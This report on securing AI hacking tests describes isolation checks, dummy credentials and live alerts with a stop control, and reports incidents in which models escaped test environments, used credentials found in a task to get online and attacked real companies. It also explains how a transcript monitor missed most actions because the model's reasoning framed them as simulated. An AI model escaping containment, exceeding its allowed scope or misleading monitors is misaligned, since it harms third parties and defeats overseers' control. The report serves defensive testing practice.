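Some tests need internet access, since real attackers use it. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access in its test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. It is safer to send all traffic through a program that lets the model read a fixed list of sites but not log in or upload anything. Blocking internet access doesn't help if the model can break out of the environment, as OpenAI's models did. Anthropic wants testers to have each model try to escape before the test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

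**Checks before each run.** A script should try to connect from every machine to an outside server that the team owns, and the run should start only if all attempts fail. The check has to be automatic, because Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. The script should also look up every fictional name again, because someone may have registered it since the last run. For domains, the team can use names ending in ".test", which nobody can register, though they make the scenario less realistic.

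The script should also confirm that the task is possible and that the model can give up. Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a target that shuts down after 24 hours may do so in the middle of a run. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

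**Credentials.** Any password or key in the test environment should not work anywhere else. A tester can try each one from outside to confirm that it fails. Mythos 5 first got online with credentials it found in the task. If the shop lets an AI agent attack a copy of its gateway, the copied refund tool should hold a key to a dummy payment service. The security company whose scanner installed the malware also needed this rule, because the scanner held credentials for a live database.

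**Live alerts and a stop control**

Suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, so ordinary monitoring raises constant false alarms. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for live alerts, because a random 5 percent sample would have had only a 30 percent chance of including any of Anthropic's seven bad runs.

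An alarm on connections to outside addresses is simpler because it doesn't have to judge what the model is trying to do, and the model's explanations can't affect it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

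The alarm should pause the run automatically, and someone on duty day and night should be able to cut the network and cancel the credentials. The team should practise this before the first run, especially since Microsoft hasn't yet published the shutdown guidance it promised. Stopping the model doesn't withdraw a package it has already published, so the team also needs a plan to remove such material and warn the people affected.

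Clear instructions help, but they can't replace these controls. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier.

### What the companies have adopted

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that the company follows and has asked outside testers to commit to if they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking.

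| Requirement | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections blocked by default | Adopted, with case-by-case exceptions | Promises new rules on internet access |
| Isolation checked before each run | Adopted | Says it needs a more systematic review before each run |
| Credentials that work only in the test | Partly: API keys stay outside the environment, but there is no rule for credentials planted in a test | Not mentioned |
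| Live alerts and a stop control | Adopted: a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Promises better detection and more manual review |

Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may encourage the model to treat what it finds as simulated.

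Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. That is a fairly easy test, since Anthropic built them after the first three incidents were discovered. The practices for outside testers also give Anthropic no way to verify that a tester follows them, so a second misunderstanding could go unnoticed until a run goes wrong.

Irregular says it has fixed all known issues. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, but its statement didn't specify them. Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and decided it didn't have to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had made sure the three affected companies knew, but other developers also need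 this information to check their own tests. Anthropic's incidents went back to January, and it started looking for them only because OpenAI had published its own.
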